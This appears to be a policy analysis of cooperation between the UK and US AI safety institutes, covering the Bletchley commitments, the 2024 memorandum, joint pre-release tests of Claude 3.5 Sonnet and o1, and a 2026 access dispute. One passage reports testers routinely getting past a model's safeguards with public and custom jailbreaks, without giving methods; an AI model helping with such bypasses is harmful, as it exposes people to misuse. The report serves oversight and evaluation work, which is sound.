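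Biden's executive order had already drawn attention away from the summit. Nover noted in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* that the order gave people more to study than a declaration of intent. Dev Saxena, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, credited Downing Street with a great event but thought the White House had produced the most detailed AI policy of any American administration.

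Officials on both sides denied any tension. A British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had shared their plan for an institute months earlier, and that the two governments had timed the announcement for the summit. Sunak said he had wanted other countries to develop institutes and work closely with Britain's. Clifford described weekly and then daily contact with the White House and the Commerce Department before the event.

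These officials had an obvious interest in playing down a dispute between allies, and the one who mentioned advance notice was anonymous. Mian recalled that the United States had "confirmed" its institute shortly before the summit. That is compatible with earlier private warnings, but suggests that London had no firm answer until then.

The criticism is fair about publicity, since Sunak lost some of the credit he had hoped for. But an American institute was more valuable to Britain than extra publicity, because the testing statement gave governments the main role for models developed in their own countries. Without a body in Washington that understood evaluations, British testers would have had no obvious counterpart to compare methods or results with.

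Greg Clark, the committee's chair, was more concerned that Britain was falling behind on ordinary regulation. He pointed out that the American institute would write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as algorithmic discrimination, while Mian could not yet say whether the British one would. Mian replied that Britain's existing regulators were already using their own powers to address such problems. The two institutes would therefore not be identical, although both would evaluate advanced models.

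### Whether the companies kept their word

Some participants at Bletchley doubted that voluntary promises would be enough. The Chair's Summary records suggestions that governments would eventually have to put the promises into law, and that in some cases developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The participants left these ideas for later summits. That December, MPs asked Donelan whether an AI bill was coming in the current session. She said no and pointed to the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a House of Commons transcript.

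Clifford was frank with MPs about the weakness of that agreement, saying that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He believed they had entered into it in good faith, but explained why they might find it hard to keep. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor. By late 2023 it had several, and every further month of testing would delay a new product.

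In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported that the institute had begun testing leading companies' models before their release, as the companies had agreed at Bletchley. It did not name any of the models. That same week, the Financial Times reported that companies wanted the institute to work faster, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). They also wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. These were reasonable questions for companies planning a release, and the Bletchley statement had not answered them.

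Press accounts that spring suggested some developers were withholding their models until after release. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the reported problems, "if accurate, a major concern". The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons. The committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described such refusals as a breach of the Bletchley agreement.

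The press accounts and Hogarth's statement could both be true, since the institute may have received some models early and others late or not at all. The committee's charge of a breach is harder to support because the published statement contained no specific obligation. A company that withheld a model would still have gone against what ministers said it had promised.

Britain's new Labour government replied in January 2025 that it was still working to secure access agreements for testing models before and after release, according to the law firm Wiggin. It also promised legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing, but said the purpose was to strengthen its role in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. Such a law would make the institute harder to close, but would not force companies to submit their models.

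Under the voluntary system, the institute examined 16 models in its first year, according to officials cited in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). The New York Times reported that the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. But the total of 16 does not distinguish models that companies provided before release from those already on sale, so it does not show whether the companies did what Sunak had announced.

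One known case conflicted with the British account of the agreement. Google DeepMind did not give the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March 2025, as TIME confirmed in reporting quoted in *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. Google replied that it had shared the model with the institute, but this did not address the complaint about timing. The lawmakers also wanted the company to define "deployment" clearly, Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The Bletchley participants had not defined the term, even though a company could release a model to some users well before a full launch.

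The same company did give the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, according to a parliamentary question in January 2026. Asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on which models it had received, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Some secrecy may help persuade companies to cooperate, but it also lets a company withhold a model without the public finding out. The committee had hoped to prevent this by naming companies that refused.

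## From the promises to the memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo signed the memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, and the partnership took effect immediately. Both governments traced it to the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes the two countries as "following through on commitments" from Bletchley by working together on tests for the most advanced models.

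Talks had begun within a week of the summit, but the American institute had no director until February 2024 and no money of its own until March.

In a written statement to the UK Parliament on 16 April, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan said the institutes were "already" working together to align their scientific approaches and develop sets of evaluations. She did not give a starting date or name a project. Two weeks earlier, the American press release had described the two countries' plans in almost the same words. Her statement is reasonable evidence that the institutes were in contact by mid-April, but not that they had done technical work together before the signing.

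### The published terms

On 2 April the UK government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note summarising "key elements" of the memorandum. The government's publication page offers this note but not the signed text. The note contains no budget, deadlines or procedure for ending the partnership, though the signed memorandum may cover some of these points.

The note lists only what the two institutes "intend" to do. Their overall aim was an "interoperable" programme of work, in which each could use the other's methods and results. The table compares the note's terms with what the governments had said in November.

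| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Memorandum, April 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Governments would plan to work towards shared ways of testing | The institutes intend to develop a shared approach, including methods, infrastructure and processes | More specific |
| Joint test | None, though someone outside the company should evaluate new models before and after release | At least one joint exercise on a "publicly accessible model" | New, but with no mention of testing before release |
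| Research | Governments would plan to develop arrangements for collaboration | The institutes intend to collaborate on technical research, partly to bring policy closer together | Firmer |
| Personnel | Governments would plan to explore secondments | The institutes intend to explore exchanges | Almost none |
| Information | Governments would plan to share test results with countries where a model will be in use, if this is secure and appropriate | The institutes intend to share information from all their activities, within national laws and contracts | Covers more information, but contracts are now an explicit limit |
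| Other countries | A group of governments would work towards shared methods, and later standards | Both governments remain committed to similar partnerships elsewhere and intend to work on international standards | Carried over |

The joint test was the most useful addition because outsiders could check whether it had happened. A joint test should produce results, while two institutes can claim to be collaborating on research after only a few video calls.

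A publicly accessible model is one that people outside the company can already use, on a website or by downloading it. Testing one is a sensible first exercise because two teams can try their methods on the same system and compare results without needing a company's secrets. It was probably also the most the American institute could offer in April 2024, when it had no agreement with any company for access to unreleased models. But a test after release can't warn a company before the public starts using its model. Donelan told Parliament that the joint work would prepare Britain to evaluate the next generation of models, so she seems to have seen the exercise as practice for testing models before release.

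### What an institute can pass on

The institutes agreed to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts matter because each institute gets access to a company's unreleased models by agreement with that company.

Suppose a company lets the British institute test a new model on condition that the findings stay confidential, and the testers discover a way past the model's safeguards. They can tell the company, but not their American colleagues unless the agreement allows it or the company consents. A company's terms with one government can therefore limit what the other learns. National law may restrict sharing further, for example when a finding draws on classified knowledge of weapons or includes a trade secret.

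The limit exists because companies would hand over less if anything they gave to London could go straight to Washington, and the testers would then have less to share with anyone. A company can also agree to the exchange. In June 2024, within three months of the signing, Anthropic reported that the British institute had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and had shared its results with the American institute, which had no agreement of its own to test the model.

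### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

The American institute announced its first two agreements with companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. The agreements set out how it would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to evaluate and reduce risks.

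These agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding. Either company could still refuse to provide a model. But the agreements went further than the published statement from Bletchley, because two named companies had accepted a framework for testing before release. NIST did not say how long before release the testers would receive a model, or whether they would see more of it than an ordinary customer.

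Under the agreements, the American institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration" with the British one. Because both institutes could get the same unreleased model, they could now do the kind of joint test that the memorandum had left out.

### The joint tests of 2024

The institutes published their first joint results on 19 November 2024, for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. They published results for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. In both cases they had tested the model and given the company their findings before the public could use it, which was more than the memorandum had called for.

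The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They shared the model, the subject areas and the published report, but each had its own questions and tasks. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the testing "parallel", which is more accurate than "joint".

Both exercises covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. Testers asked the models questions with known answers and had experts examine how they worked. They also set them up as agents, meaning that a model could use software tools and take a series of steps to finish a task. For comparison, they ran models that were already available, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The main scores from the two reports, including NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*,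 were:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that humans achieved | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
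| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On cybersecurity, the institutes reached opposite results about o1. The Americans found that it beat every comparison model, solving 18 of their 40 challenges while the next best solved 14. It solved three cryptography challenges that no other model did. The British found o1 ten percentage points behind the best comparison model on their apprentice tasks. Both results could be correct, since the tasks were different and the British had written many of theirs privately. A government that had seen only one set of results would have formed a different view of the model, which is a good reason to have two institutes test it. The opposite results also show that the institutes were still far from a shared method.

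The scores are also hard to compare between months. In November the highest published score on the British apprentice tasks was 36%. In December one of the comparison models scored 46%, although all of them had featured in the November exercise. The British institute may have changed its set-up or chosen different models to run on that test, or the scores may vary a lot. The institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. They also reported that their version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they adapted their software to help it recover from mistakes. A better-optimised version might have scored higher.

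In biology, the American institute found that both models did about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions. The upgraded Sonnet did much worse than human experts in most cases, but it improved and sometimes beat them when testers gave it specialised biology software. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model, so the public cannot check whether the two institutes agreed.

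The institutes also tested the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards, which they did not do in the o1 exercise. The American team used publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests, and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British team added jailbreaks of its own and could get past them routinely. Anthropic therefore knew before the launch that two teams using different methods had been able to bypass the safeguards.

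The American institute also had help from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies when it tested o1. This supports DSIT's 2023 argument for government testing. But both institutes had limited time with the models and called their findings preliminary.

The partnership also helped to form a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the two countries and others joined in 2024. The network now has ten members and no longer has "safety" in its name, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reports from the network's July meeting in Seoul.

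### After the changes of government

By the time of the joint tests, Labour had replaced the Conservative government that signed the memorandum. President Trump's return to office in January 2025 was a bigger challenge for the partnership, and both institutes changed their names that year.

Cooperation continued through 2025. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each institute tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

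The institutes divided the work at OpenAI. The British team began testing safeguards against biological misuse in May, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In July CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. It found two, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed them within one business day. Each institute had its own voluntary agreement with each company.

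Both governments described this work as a partnership. CAISI had completed its research and evaluations "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaboration with CAISI successful. All four organisations had reasons to present the work favourably, but their accounts agree, and the companies described specific flaws they had fixed. Since 2024, the institutes had moved from testing finished models shortly before launch to working with developers for months at a time to strengthen safeguards. This is probably more useful to the companies, but it gives the public fewer scores to compare.

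### The 2025 technology agreement

On 18 September 2025 President Trump and Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, an agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025).

Unlike the 2024 memorandum, this one is public in full, as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*. One item in its long list covers the institutes, which are to pursue a shared mission of "secure AI innovation" by working towards best practice in measuring AI models and developing standards for them, improving their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. The item does not mention joint tests or sharing information about particular models. Staff exchanges were still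 an aim 17 months after the two governments first agreed to explore them.

The memorandum explicitly creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either side can withdraw by giving notice. If they cannot agree on a date, the withdrawal normally takes effect after 180 days. The memorandum was also to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. The institutes' cooperation was thus in the same document as unrelated commercial matters, and a dispute over food or tax could delay all of it.

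The 2025 UK-US tech deal fell through almost immediately over American farm products, online safety rules and Britain's tax on digital services, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. Talks restarted by February 2026, but Kirkwood still described the revival as "partial" that October. The damage to the institutes was probably limited, because the 2025 text left existing agreements between the two governments unchanged. The institutes had been working together before the deal and did not need it to continue.

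### The dispute over access in 2026

A more direct threat came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter.

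The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, rather than from CAISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because the companies were American. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access.

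The administration's concern was reasonable. A model that is good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in government networks, and officials would want to fix those before more people had access to the model. But if American agencies took most of the time before a launch, British testers would get the model too late to influence it. In 2024 both institutes had managed to test two models before release.

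The published terms of the April 2024 memorandum gave Britain little basis for objecting. They cover what the institutes do together and tell each other, but not which models a company gives to either of them. The safety testing statement from Bletchley also gave Britain little basis, since it left the testing of American models mainly to the US government.

The administration reversed its decision in October, as the Telegraph reported on the 11th. American developers could again give the British institute early access without going against the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days and argue that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

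They suggest that the institute should rely less on testing models before release. It could help build a British industry of independent AI testers, for example, or concentrate on research into subjects such as verifying what AI agents do. Its evaluation software, Inspect, already has users among other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States. No foreign government can interrupt that work by asking a company to withhold a model. But British ministers would not learn from research and software what a particular new model can do before their citizens start using it. To find that out, the institute still needs the companies to cooperate and Washington not to object.
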